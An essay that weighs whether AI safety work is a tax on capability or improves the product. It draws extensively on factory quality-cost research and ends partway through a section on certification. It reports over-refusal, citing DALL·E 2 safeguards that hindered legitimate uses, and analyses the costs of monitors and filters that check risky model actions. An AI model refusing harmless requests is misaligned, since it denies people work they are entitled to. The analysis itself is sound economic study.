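# When AI safety work improves the product and when it costs capability

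## What it means for safety work to help a product or to cost it something

Companies that build large AI models try to make them less likely to do harm. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, monitor it once customers have it, and sometimes hold it back. Each of these is a safety intervention, meaning a step a developer takes with a model, its training, its deployment or its release mainly to reduce harm. All of them use money, computing power or time. People in the industry often say that developers get this back because a safer model is also a better product. Critics say that safety work mostly makes models less capable and costs money. Which view is right affects how much safety work a company will do when nobody requires it.

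### What the companies claim

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the optimistic case that safety work helps the product. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of "synergies" between the company's safety research and building models that businesses want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, went further in a talk at Stanford's business school (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She said that business customers do not want a Claude that produces harmful output or hallucinates more (states invented things as fact), and that until recently safety and business had been "100% in alignment".

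Both have also described a downside. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and that its "safety stuff" made this even harder, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Daniela Amodei's "100%" applied only to the past. She said models now gain abilities so quickly that "the tension is about time". Her example was Anthropic's decision to hold back a new class of models, Mythos, from general release until software makers had patched the flaws that attackers might use the models to exploit. Customers wanted Mythos, and telling them to wait was uncomfortable.

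These statements are easier to reconcile if we ask which safety work each one is about. Kahn reports that Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, filters papers on dangerous viruses out of the training text, uses separate AI models to check prompts and answers, and investigates suspicious users. Training on principles could plausibly make Claude better at doing what a bank asks of it, but catching North Korean fraudsters who use Claude to get IT jobs doesn't help it with the bank's spreadsheets. Neither executive offered a measurement, and both have a product to sell. Kahn says businesses pick Claude largely because it does their tasks better, especially coding, so its sales alone are weak evidence of what safety contributed.

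The optimistic case has the same shape as an old argument about factories, and it comes apart into three claims:

- Oversight reduces defects.
- Fewer defects lower total cost or raise output.
- What holds for factory defects on both counts also holds for AI safety.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Oversight is an example. In its broad sense, it means that people, software or outside bodies check what a process or system does and have the power to correct or stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, prefer a narrower sense, using "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. They concede that the distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary, since a human inspector at the end of an automated production line can be seen as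 an overseer of the line or as a component of it. The broad sense covers both control and oversight. Their warning also applies to both: some automated systems include a person whose job is to approve automated decisions with no real room for judgment, and there is little reason to expect this to reduce defects.

An inspector who catches every faulty part may still cost more than the faults did. Quality managers therefore track prevention, appraisal (inspection and testing) and failure costs separately. Total cost falls only if the decreases in some of these costs exceed the increases in others.

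The claim that what holds for factories also holds for AI is the weakest of the three. Both the maker and the buyer would call a cracked engine part defective. But when a model gives a competent answer to a customer who wants to build a weapon, the customer gets what he asked for. We can call that answer a defect only by a standard other than customer satisfaction, and the sales argument for safety depends on customer satisfaction.

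### The alignment tax

Critics in this dispute use the term "alignment tax" for the net loss of capability, usefulness, money or time from making an AI system safer. "Alignment" is the work of getting the system to do what people intend. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, he saw two ways to deal with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among them. The other is to reduce it, by finding methods that are easier to align or by advancing those that already are.

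LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes a range from "Max Tax", where aligning the system destroys all its performance, to the best case, "No Tax", where the system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. A later essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, questions whether "No Tax" is the best case, suggesting that safety work may leave a system better than it was. A negative tax is the same as a quality complement, meaning safety work that on balance gives the developer a more useful or cheaper product.

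In an early experiment, the same alignment method raised or lowered capability depending on the model and the test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) ran ordinary capability tests on language models of different sizes, with and without a long text placed before the user's request. The largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The text consisted of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Few alignment methods take less effort. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did significantly worse with the text, presumably because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the text lowered scores slightly at every size. The paper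 reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". The researchers warned that heavier interventions might well reduce capability where this one did not.

### The forms the cost takes

Lower benchmark scores are the easiest drawback of safety work to see, and the one researchers have measured most often. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated lost performance from the expense of development and from delay. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. If the safer model matches the old one only when it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer, the performance tax is 100%.

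The same arithmetic works for any safety measure that makes some tasks more expensive to run. If it multiplies the cost by *k* on a fraction *f* of tasks, and leaves the rest alone, then

extra running cost = *f* × (*k* − 1).

Generating four answers instead of one on a tenth of all tasks adds 30% to the total cost. (Leike's essay gives 40%, which counts all four runs as extra.) *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the same kind of calculation to answer the common objection that a company with expensive safeguards will lose to one without them. If a company spends a hundred times as much on the one action in a thousand that could be catastrophic, in order to check it, the whole system costs about 10% more. But something has to pick out those actions. If a cautious filter flags 5% of actions instead of 0.1%, the extra cost rises from 10% to nearly 500%,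 and a filter that flags too few lets dangerous actions through.

Computing is also waiting. A check that runs before each answer delays the answer, and a user may mind that more than the bill.

Leike also counts over-refusal, where a model declines or blocks a harmless request, as lost performance, even though a standard test may never show it. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. Its cautious safeguards at launch made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and so a worse model for people with those purposes.

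A developer pays development costs once per model, not once per question. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the share can fall as models grow.

The last cost is a later release. OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through this kind of training, but by the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect the trend to continue by itself, because models will at some point do work that people struggle to judge, and the old methods will no longer be enough. Daniela Amodei's remark about time concerns a different delay. With Mythos, Anthropic was waiting for other people to repair their software, and improving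 its own training methods would not have shortened the wait.

### Two meanings of "complement"

The claim that safety and capability go together can mean that one piece of work improves both. For example, a model trained to admit when it does not know something misleads fewer people and is also more useful. The claim can also mean that safety and capability are complements in the economic sense, where more of one raises the value of the other, as with cars and roads. Safety work would then make each further gain in capability worth more.

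Let *V*(*c*, *s*) be the developer's profit, after all costs, from a model with capability *c* and an amount *s* of safety work. More safety work pays for itself when ∂*V*/∂*s* > 0. Safety and capability are complements in the economist's sense when ∂²*V*/∂*c*∂*s* > 0, meaning that additional safety work is worth more on a more capable model. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a monitoring system costs 5. On a weak model that drafts emails, it prevents mistakes that would have cost 1, so the developer loses 4 and the monitoring is a tax. On a strong model that moves money between accounts, it brings in 12 because customers will not sign up without it, so the developer gains 7 and the monitoring is a quality complement.

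We can expect this pattern where safety work reduces errors, because errors compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a one-step task 98% of the time but a twenty-step task only 67% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it finishes the twenty-step task 90% of the time. An improvement that hardly anyone would notice in single answers therefore matters a great deal once a model is capable enough to take on long tasks. The coding results of Askell and colleagues fit this pattern, since the alignment text hurt small models and helped large ones. Lambada was an exception, where the text caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size.

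Greater capability can also make safety testing more expensive. Customers are more eager to get a more capable model right away, so each month of testing loses more sales.

### Peak performance and conformance quality

Manufacturers distinguish a product's peak performance from its conformance quality, which is how reliably it meets its specification. A product can be good in either respect and poor in the other. For example, a sports car that fails to start one morning in ten has high peak performance but poor conformance quality.

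*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what current AI models can do and what they do reliably. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on these questions, which come in families of four close variants. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, and they solved every family when they had four tries and needed only one success. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient score and the strict one ranged from about 8 percentage points to 80.

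The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the failure rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. The gap is still informative because the lenient scores show that these models could do the tasks but did not do them every time. Kelly and colleagues point out that people can use a model for many automated workflows and critical tasks only if they are highly confident that it will not fail. Greater reliability would therefore allow uses that a higher peak score would not.

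The optimistic case is strongest here. When Anthropic's head of the Americas, Kate Jensen, explained the company's appeal to Kahn, she asked, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Her question is about conformance, and safety work that improves conformance could be worth a lot even if it sets no benchmark records. *Humanity's First Exam* did not test whether any safety work improves it, though, and some might make it worse. For example, a model that starts refusing one harmless request in fifty keeps its peak performance but becomes less reliable. Conformance also depends on whose specification the model is following, so a model that carries out a fraudster's instructions without error still conforms perfectly.

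### The ledger

To tell whether a given measure is a tax or a complement, one has to add up everything it does. For the developer:

net gain = added usefulness + failure costs that the developer avoids − running cost − lost useful output − delay

Running cost includes development expense, spread over the life of the model. Added usefulness and lost useful output count only to the extent that they affect the developer's sales or prices.

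For society as a whole, safety work has another large benefit, which is that other people avoid failure costs. A harm to people outside a transaction, which neither the seller nor the buyer counts, is an externality. Daniela Amodei used the word in the Stanford talk that McDowell published. She said safety includes asking in advance what "unintended externalities" a technology might have, which she thought the founders of social media companies had not done. Her definition of safety therefore includes harms to outsiders, although her business case for it is based on what customers want.

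Whether a safety measure is worth its cost can depend on whose gains are counted. Suppose a measure costs the developer 8 and prevents failures that would cost the developer 3 and other people 20. The developer's net gain is 3 − 8 = −5, so for the developer the measure is an alignment tax. Society's net gain is 3 + 20 − 8 = 15. A critic who calls the measure a burden on the developer and an advocate who calls it worthwhile are both right, and more data on the model's performance would not resolve their disagreement. A rule that made the developer pay for some of the harm to others could change its decision. The developer would break even on the measure if it had to bear a quarter of the 20.

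Safety work can also benefit the developer while making society worse off. Suppose a filter costs the developer 2 and saves it 6 in bad publicity, but blocks harmless questions whose answers were worth 10 to the people who asked. If few of them stop paying, the developer gains 4 and society loses 6. Delay also affects the two differently. A sale lost to a rival during the delay is a loss to the developer but mostly a transfer for society, whereas a patient's longer wait for a useful tool is a real loss that appears in no company's accounts.

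The entries for failure are also harder to fill in than the rest. A company knows roughly what a filter or a month's delay will cost, but it can't be sure that the failures it guards against would have happened. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that companies may later wish they had paid for precautions, but beforehand they think more about a faster rival or the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary. If the 3 in the example stands for a 1% chance of losing 300, then 99 in 100 companies that skip the measure will see only the 8 they saved.

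## How preventing defects changes a factory's costs

Manufacturers have argued since the 1950s about whether fewer defects lower total cost or raise output, and they first had to agree on which costs to count. Their usual scheme includes the prevention and appraisal costs already mentioned, along with internal failure costs, from defects the factory finds before delivery, and external failure costs, from defects found afterwards. Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006), in *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, found that companies that track quality costs use this scheme more than any other, although most quality programmes don't track them.

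Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann, in *Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*, compared factories using a German industrial standard that classifies quality costs. Prevention costs include training, audits, certifying suppliers and working out in advance how a part might fail. Appraisal costs include inspectors, test equipment and laboratory work. Scrap and rework are internal failure costs, while warranty claims and returned goods are external ones. The American Society for Quality, quoted in IISE's *Measuring the cost of quality*, includes in the cost of poor quality any cost that a company would not have had "if quality were perfect", so an inspector's wages count even on days when she finds nothing wrong.

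Suppose a factory makes *N* units, a share *d* of them defective, and its inspectors catch a share *q* of the defects. If a caught defect costs *a* and an escaped one costs *b*, then

total quality cost = prevention + inspection + *N* × *d* × [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

Better inspection raises *q*, which replaces expensive failures with cheaper ones, but the factory still makes just as many bad units. Prevention lowers *d*, which reduces both internal and external failures.

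The gap between *a* and *b* can be large. David Garvin, a Harvard Business School professor who studied quality, said in an interview with Flower (1990) that costs rise tenfold with each further stage of production and operations. He gave the example of a wrong hospital bill. If the hospital catches the error before mailing the bill, it loses a sheet of paper and ten seconds of a typist's time. If the bill reaches the patient, the hospital has to handle a complaint, re-enter and remail the bill, and wait longer for its money.

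### Juran's cheapest defect rate and Crosby's free quality

Joseph Juran, whose *Quality Control Handbook* came out in 1951, called failure costs "gold in the mine". He estimated that avoidable failures cost a typical factory $500 to $1,000 a year per production worker (Garvin, 1987, *Competing on the Eight Dimensions of Quality*). Executives learned from the book to spend on prevention as long as it cost less than the failures it prevented.

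Under this rule, a factory should usually stop before it reaches zero defects. The first defects are cheap to prevent because they have obvious causes, such as a worn tool or a bad supplier. The last ones have obscure causes, and preventing them costs more than it saves. Total cost is lowest somewhere in between, at the "economic quality level". Foster (1996), in *An examination of the relationship between conformance and quality-related costs*, notes that critics objected to this level because it accepts imperfect quality.

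Philip Crosby, the best known of these critics, argued in *Quality Is Free* (1979) that a factory should always aim for zero defects. The slogan "Zero Defects" came from the Martin Company, which built Pershing missiles for the US Army and at first kept their quality high only through a huge inspection effort. According to Garvin, Martin then promised to deliver a perfect missile a month early, which left almost no time for the usual inspections, so managers asked every employee to build it right the first time. The missile arrived on time in February 1962 and was fully operational in less than 24 hours, instead of the usual 90 days or more. This is weak evidence about ordinary production, because it was a single missile that everybody in the plant was watching. Garvin also notes that the programme Martin built on this success relied mostly on motivating workers and had few formal techniques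 for solving problems.

An example shows how Juran and Crosby can both be right. A factory makes 10,000 units, and its inspectors catch 80% of defects. Each defect costs $40 if caught and $200 if it escapes.

| | Defective units | Prevention | Inspection | Caught defects | Escaped defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 500 (5%) | $0 | $10,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $46,000 |
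| Some prevention | 100 (1%) | $12,000 | $10,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $29,200 |
| Heavy prevention | 10 (0.1%) | $32,000 | $10,000 | $320 | $400 | $42,720 |
| The same defect rate after learning | 10 (0.1%) | $12,000 | $2,000 | $320 | $400 | $14,720 |

The average defect costs $72 (80% of $40 plus 20% of $200). The first $12,000 of prevention removes 400 defects and saves $28,800. The next $20,000 removes only 90 more and saves $6,480. A manager who follows Juran's rule would stop at 1%, which is the right choice based on the first three rows of the table alone.

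Where she should stop depends heavily on how much an escaped defect costs. If it cost about $950 instead of $200, the extra $20,000 would pay for itself at once. Juran's own rule therefore leads to nearly zero defects for a missile, even without Crosby's argument. A factory will also stop too early if it underestimates what escaped defects cost. The German standard counts warranty claims and returns but not the customers who never buy again. Garvin describes a broader measure, by the Japanese statistician Genichi Taguchi, that includes them.

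Sources now attribute more than one version of the cost curve to Juran. CQE Academy's *Cost Of Quality History & Introduction*, a study page for a quality engineer's exam, shows a Juran graph on which total cost is lowest at 100% conformance, so the dispute is easier to follow as one between two models than between two men.

### How learning moves the cheapest defect rate

The first three rows of the table assume that the costs of prevention and inspection never change. Fine dropped that assumption in *Quality Improvement and Learning in Productive Systems* (1986). Economists already knew about learning curves, which show the cost of a unit falling as a factory gains experience making it. Fine proposed that costs fall faster when the experience comes from making good units. This is plausible because workers who find the cause of a defect learn something about the process they can reuse.

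In Fine's model, the best quality level depends on which costs the experience lowers. If it lowers the direct cost of manufacturing, the best level starts very high and falls a little over time, presumably because lessons learned early lower costs for more years. It always stays above the level that would be best without learning. If the experience lowers the cost of quality control, the best level keeps rising.

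The case where quality control gets cheaper reconciles Juran with Crosby. For certain values of the model's parameters, a manager who weighs the cost of prevention against the cost of failure in any given year will accept some defects, as Juran would advise. By the next year prevention and inspection have become cheaper, so the same calculation gives a lower defect rate. The rate she aims for keeps falling towards zero, though it isn't zero in any one year.

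The last row of the table shows the factory's costs if, after some time at 0.1%, it needs only $2,000 of inspection and $12,000 of prevention to stay there. Its total falls to $14,720 a year, about half of the $29,200 it paid at Juran's stopping point, so Crosby is right. While the factory is still learning, however, it pays $42,720 a year, which is $13,520 more than at Juran's stopping point. Once the learning is complete, it saves $14,480 a year. If the learning takes one year, the factory recovers its money within the next. If it takes five, the factory needs almost five more to break even, and a firm that is short of cash may not last that long. The comparison also favors Crosby slightly, because a factory that stayed at 1% would have learned something too.

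At ten defects, the inspectors cut the cost of eight failures from $200 to $40 each. This saves $1,280, but the inspectors cost $2,000. On these numbers the factory would do slightly better without inspection, unless the inspectors also help it learn. In Fine's later model, *A Quality Control Model with Learning Effects*, a factory inspects partly in the hope of catching a machine while it is producing bad output, so that the operators can find the cause and remove it.

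Another model, in *Process Improvement, Quality, and Learning Effects*, describes a monopolist that chooses its price, output and spending on quality together. Its quality rises over time while the effort it puts into improving and checking quality falls. All of these results come from assumptions about how factories learn. Levin (2000), in *Organizational Learning and the Transfer of Knowledge*, provides some direct evidence that quality improves with experience. Reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports* showed that a car model becomes more reliable over the years in which its maker produces it, though this isn't evidence that quality gets cheaper.

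### Comparing good factories with bad ones

In 1981 and 1982, Garvin visited almost every American factory that made room air conditioners. He also visited factories in Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported his figures in August 1983. The median American manufacturer had 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, and the median Japanese manufacturer had fewer than one. The average American rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times the Japanese rate.

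American manufacturers objected. Irwin Hersh of Emerson Quiet Kool said that companies define defects very differently, and that his own company counted paint dots and crooked labels as defects. Different definitions could explain part of the gap in assembly-line defects, but they don't explain the gap in service calls well, since few people call a repairman about a crooked label.

Assembly lines were laid out similarly in both countries, and Garvin did not think that technology or culture explained the difference. He thought the Japanese were better at "doing the little things right". They reviewed defect data every day, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Reports from repair workers reached Japanese factories within a month, but took between a month and a year to reach American ones. Supervisors at most Japanese plants believed that quality came first, while most American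 supervisors said their top priority was the production schedule.

Garvin's defect counts do not show what the Japanese factories spent to achieve them. He told Flower that, in his view, quality in "Cadillac terms", meaning luxury and features, costs more, while quality in "Toyota terms", meaning a car that meets its specification and rarely breaks down, costs less. Flower also reports that exhaustive testing had not guaranteed high quality in the factories Garvin studied. This fits the formula, because testing changes *q* but not *d*.

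Researchers at MIT made a larger comparison of car assembly plants, the International Assembly Plant Study, which became famous through the book *The Machine That Changed the World*. According to MacDuffie and Pil's *The International Assembly Plant Study*, it concluded that the best plants owed their advantage to "lean" production, the approach associated with Toyota. The researchers measured the hours of work that went into each vehicle, adjusting for how much of the work each plant did in-house. They measured quality with a survey of American buyers after about four months of ownership, counting only defects that an assembly plant could have caused, such as water leaks and scratched paint.

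MacDuffie and Pil's *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study* reports that Japanese-owned plants in Japan averaged 16.2 hours per vehicle and about 55 defects per 100 vehicles in 1993–94. American-owned plants in North America averaged 21.7 hours and 63 defects. European plants had improved the most since 1989, from 36.9 hours to 25.3 and from 91 defects to 61, though their defect figures cover only the models they sold in the United States, which were mostly expensive.

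The Japanese plants led on both productivity and quality, and the American and European plants improved on both at once. This conflicts with the idea that a factory needs more labour to improve quality. But plants in newer car-making countries such as South Korea, Brazil and Mexico became more productive while their defects rose by about 10%. MacDuffie and Pil attribute that rise mainly to labour conflict in Korea and a rush to meet demand there. And by 1993–94 the European plants had about as few defects as the American ones but still needed more hours of labour. Productivity and quality often went together because the same companies were good at both, which does not show whether one caused the other.

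MacDuffie and Pil knew of some plants that had raised quality mainly by inspecting and repairing finished cars. They expected these plants to have higher costs than plants that built cars properly the first time, but they did not report testing this.

### What happens when a factory's quality spending changes

A better test is to follow the same factories over time and see whether failure costs fall when spending on prevention and appraisal rises. Carr and Ponemon (1994) did this with 47 pulp and paper mills over four years. According to Sisto's (2003) summary, mills that spent more on prevention and appraisal had lower external failure costs. The effect was strong where quality was poor and weaker where it was already high, as Juran's model predicts. Neither kind of spending had a statistically significant link with internal failure costs.

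Inspection may explain that last result. When an inspector catches a bad roll of paper, a failure that would have been external becomes internal, so more inspection can raise internal failure costs while prevention lowers them. If the mills relied heavily on inspection, the two effects could cancel out. The mills seem to have done more to keep defects from reaching customers than to prevent them.

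Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, got a result closer to Crosby's. He analysed quality costs reported by 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies. Most of the units kept reducing their failure costs while their spending on prevention and appraisal stayed the same or fell. A factory at Juran's minimum could not have done this if its cost curves had stayed fixed. Either the factories were learning, as in Fine's model, or they had started with so much waste that they could improve without spending more.

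Ittner used reported costs, which probably leave out some spending on prevention. If a machinist spends an hour finding out why a drill wanders, the accounts may well record that hour as ordinary production, so improving quality can look free even though the factory paid for the work.

Ittner, Nagar and Rajan later studied how the learning happens, using detailed records from twelve plants of one Fortune 500 company. *An Empirical Examination of Dynamic Quality-Based Learning Models* (2001) compares models in which plants learn only by reacting to problems with models in which they learn from both deliberate investment and production experience. The second kind fitted the records better. Some kinds of prevention spending brought more benefit than others. Past spending on failures also helped plants handle later failures at lower cost, which suggests that plants learn partly from their failures.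 The sample is narrow, but this is the closest look in this group of studies at the mechanism that Fine's argument needs.

Plewa and colleagues studied the largest of these samples, 204 pairs of observations collected between 2001 and 2014. In each pair, a factory reported its quality costs for the past year and for three years earlier. The factories were owned by German, Austrian and Swiss companies and made products such as machinery, electrical equipment and vehicles. In the later year, quality costs averaged 2.6% of sales, made up of 1.4 percentage points for prevention and appraisal and 1.2 for failures. Over the three years, failure costs fell by an average of 0.34 percentage points, while prevention spending hardly changed. Among the factories that gave their defect rates, the typical rate fell by about 40%.

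Plewa and colleagues also found that each percentage point of sales that a factory saved on failures went with 0.43 points less spending on prevention and appraisal. They call this "powerful evidence" for the view that quality is free, but they also say that their results are correlations and cannot identify causes.

The headline result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the factories selected themselves. Managers answered announcements, mainly in a professional magazine, and received a report comparing their factories with other participants. Companies whose quality programmes had gone badly may have been less keen to take part. Second, both costs are measured as shares of sales, and the median factory's sales grew by about 30% between the two years. Suppose a factory spends 1.4% of sales on prevention and appraisal and 1.2% on failures. If sales rise by 30% and it spends the same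 number of euros, the shares fall to about 1.08% and 0.92%, even if its staff have learned nothing about quality. Spending in the sample grew much more slowly than sales, which Plewa and colleagues interpret as a benefit of scale. Some of the 0.43 probably comes from sales growth alone.

*Is quality still free?* (2016), by the same three researchers, compared factories at different levels of quality instead of relying on changes over time. Better factories had lower total quality costs and lower failure costs, and did not spend significantly more on prevention and appraisal. But this kind of comparison cannot rule out that a well-run company may have fewer defects and lower costs for reasons that have little to do with quality control.

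### A randomised trial in Indian textile factories

To find out whether better management causes better results, someone has to change the management of some factories and leave others alone. A team of economists did this near Mumbai from 2008 to 2010. They describe the trial and its aftermath in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018). The trial covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms that wove cotton fabric and had about 270 employees each.

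Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common in these plants that 19% of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Before the trial, 93% of the plants that would get the full consulting recorded their defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type. None had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them, so they learned almost nothing from the inspections they were paying for.

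The economists randomly assigned the firms to a treatment or control group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at plants in both groups and gave each plant recommendations. They then stayed four more months at the 11 treatment firms to help carry them out. The consultants worked from a list of 38 standard practices, such as sorting defects by type, reviewing the records daily, maintaining the looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks. Treatment plants increased their use of these practices by 38 percentage points, and control plants, which received only the diagnosis and recommendations, by 12.

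The economists estimated in 2013 that defects fell by 43%, while later summaries range from about a third (Innovation Growth Lab) to roughly half (Innovations for Poverty Action). Output rose by 9.4% relative to the control firms. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, rose by 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each plant gained about $325,000 a year in profit, which on average doubled its profitability. The consultants worked at a discount, but the gain would have covered even their normal price of around $250,000 per plant within a year.

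This is the best causal evidence on the question, and it supports the claim. Fewer defects raised profit directly, because the plants scrapped less cloth and needed fewer people to mend it. However, the consultants changed many things at once. Better maintenance reduced the time that looms stood idle, and better stock control reduced the amount of yarn in storage, so we don't know how much of the $325,000 came from fewer defects. The plants also started far from good practice, near the top row of the worked example, where even Juran would have advised spending more. We therefore can't infer from the trial what a factory with a 0.1% defect rate would gain.

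An economist might ask why owners who wanted profit weren't already preventing defects, if doing so pays so well. Innovations for Poverty Action reports evidence, which it calls speculative, that the owners lacked information. They had never heard of some of the practices. They knew about others, such as measuring defects, but didn't believe these would raise profits, and competition hadn't corrected the mistake.

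When the team returned in 2017, the treatment plants were using 46% of the 38 practices on average, down from 60% after the trial but up from 25% before it. The control plants had slipped as well, so the gap between the groups was about as large as before. Output per worker was 35% higher in the treatment firms, though this time the economists had to estimate it from basic figures because they could not afford to collect detailed output data. Plants often dropped practices when the plant manager left or the directors got busy. The factory in the last row of the worked example can therefore keep its low defect rate on a much smaller budget only as long as the people who know how are still there, or have made the knowledge part of the routine.

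### Whether quality comes first

If preventing defects lowers costs, it may also help a manufacturer with other goals, such as speed and reliable delivery. The traditional view, which goes back to the management scholar Wickham Skinner in the 1960s, was that a factory that isn't wasting resources can improve in one respect only by giving up something in another.

Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, proposed that strengths build on one another in a fixed order. A factory should work on quality first. While it keeps improving quality, it should add dependable delivery, then speed, and only then work on cutting costs directly. They compared this to pouring a cone of sand, where a taller cone needs a wider base. They also thought that better quality can lower costs, but that cutting costs does not seem to improve quality.

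The data came from 167 managers at large European manufacturers, who estimated how their companies' performance had changed from 1985 to 1987 in quality, unit cost, dependability of delivery and speed of developing new products. By their estimates, 62% of the companies improved in more than one of these. If improvements came at one another's expense, most should have improved in only one.

This is evidence against a strict trade-off, but only weak evidence for the sand cone model. If each company had a 50% chance of improving in each respect, with no connection between them, 69% would improve in at least two by chance. The survey's correlations are more informative. Companies that reported bigger gains in quality were about as likely as the others to report improvements in unit cost (the correlation was 0.04). On average, quality rose by 9% and unit cost did not change. Quality may have been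 free for these companies, in that it did not raise their costs, but there is no sign that it lowered them. Ferdows and De Meyer might reply that two years is too short, since their theory predicts that cost savings come last, but they also say that they have not proved the model.

Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, pooled two decades of studies and found that manufacturers on average do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. This supports Ferdows and De Meyer only in part, because it does not show that quality has to come first. Each study's result also depended partly on how the researchers measured performance and whether they looked at plants or whole companies.

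Rosenzweig and Easton also warn that most of the studies compared different manufacturers at a single point in time, which can hide a trade-off that every factory faces. Suppose each factory can reduce defects only by slowing its line, but well-managed factories run faster than badly managed ones at any given defect rate. A survey would show that the factories with the fewest defects are often also the fastest. Their managers would report no trade-off, but any of them would still have to slow the line to reduce defects further.

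Trade-offs are also more likely for some kinds of quality than for others. In a 1987 article, Garvin lists eight kinds, including performance, features, durability and conformance, and says that improving one sometimes comes at the expense of another. Almost all the evidence that quality saves money is about conformance. A factory that adds a feature has to pay for the parts and labor, and doing so doesn't reduce scrap.

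### What the claim has earned

Reducing defects probably lowers total cost in a factory that has many defects, prevents them at the source and uses what it learns. The Indian trial provides causal evidence for factories of that kind. For a factory that already has few defects, the claim depends on learning that makes prevention and inspection cheaper, and the evidence for this comes from observational studies, some of them of companies that chose to take part. The claim is weakest for a factory that only inspects more, because it can lower its external failure costs and still pay for every bad unit it makes.

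All of these studies count only the costs that fall on the manufacturer, so they leave out externalities.

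## What inspectors, audits and certification do to factories

The textile plants near Mumbai had plenty of inspectors before the consultants came, but they still produced stained cloth. Evidence that better quality is worthwhile therefore doesn't show that oversight is, and the AI companies' claim is about oversight. They need a separate reason to think that checking people's work, with the power to correct it, leads people to do better work without sacrificing too much else.

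### How a check can change the process

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas Japanese manufacturers took up after the Second World War, doubted that inspection usually improves the product. The third of his points for managers, in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, is to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He had in mind companies that inspected their goods after making them, reworked the defective ones they could fix and scrapped the rest. Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection* calls this costly, since the company has already paid for the labour and materials in every bad unit.

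Deming objected to inspection "on a mass basis", which leaves room for checks that change the process. The simplest way they can do this is through feedback, where an inspector tells the people who run a machine what went wrong and they remove the cause. This works only if someone records the fault, reads the record while the cause can still be found, and has time to act on it. The Mumbai plants recorded their defects but mostly did nothing further with the records.

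A check can also lower the defect rate if the person who makes it can stop production. In Toyota's assembly plants, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and the line halts if the team can't fix the problem in time. If a machine slips out of adjustment at a random moment in an eight-hour shift and then makes 60 bad parts an hour, it will have made 240 on average by the time an inspector checks at the end of the shift. If a worker checks every half hour and can switch the machine off, the average is 15. Each stop loses production time, and a worker who expects to be blamed for that won't pull the cord.

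The last route is deterrence, where people take more care because someone might check. A firm that cares only about penalties will obey a rule when

chance of an honest report × chance of a penalty after it × size of the penalty > cost of obeying

If either chance is close to zero, the check achieves nothing, however large the penalty is on paper. Deterrence matters most for outside inspectors and auditors, because they may see a plant for one day a year and so can't stop a machine that goes wrong the next morning.

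### Certifying a factory's quality system

A company that buys parts can't watch its suppliers work, so it may ask them for a certificate. ISO 9001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires a company to set out its procedures, follow them, record what goes wrong and correct it. An outside auditor visits to check that it does. The auditor certifies the management system, not the product, so a company could in principle earn the certificate while consistently making something mediocre.

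Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than similar companies. Among the survivors, sales, employment and payroll also grew faster at the adopters, according to the draft of the paper.

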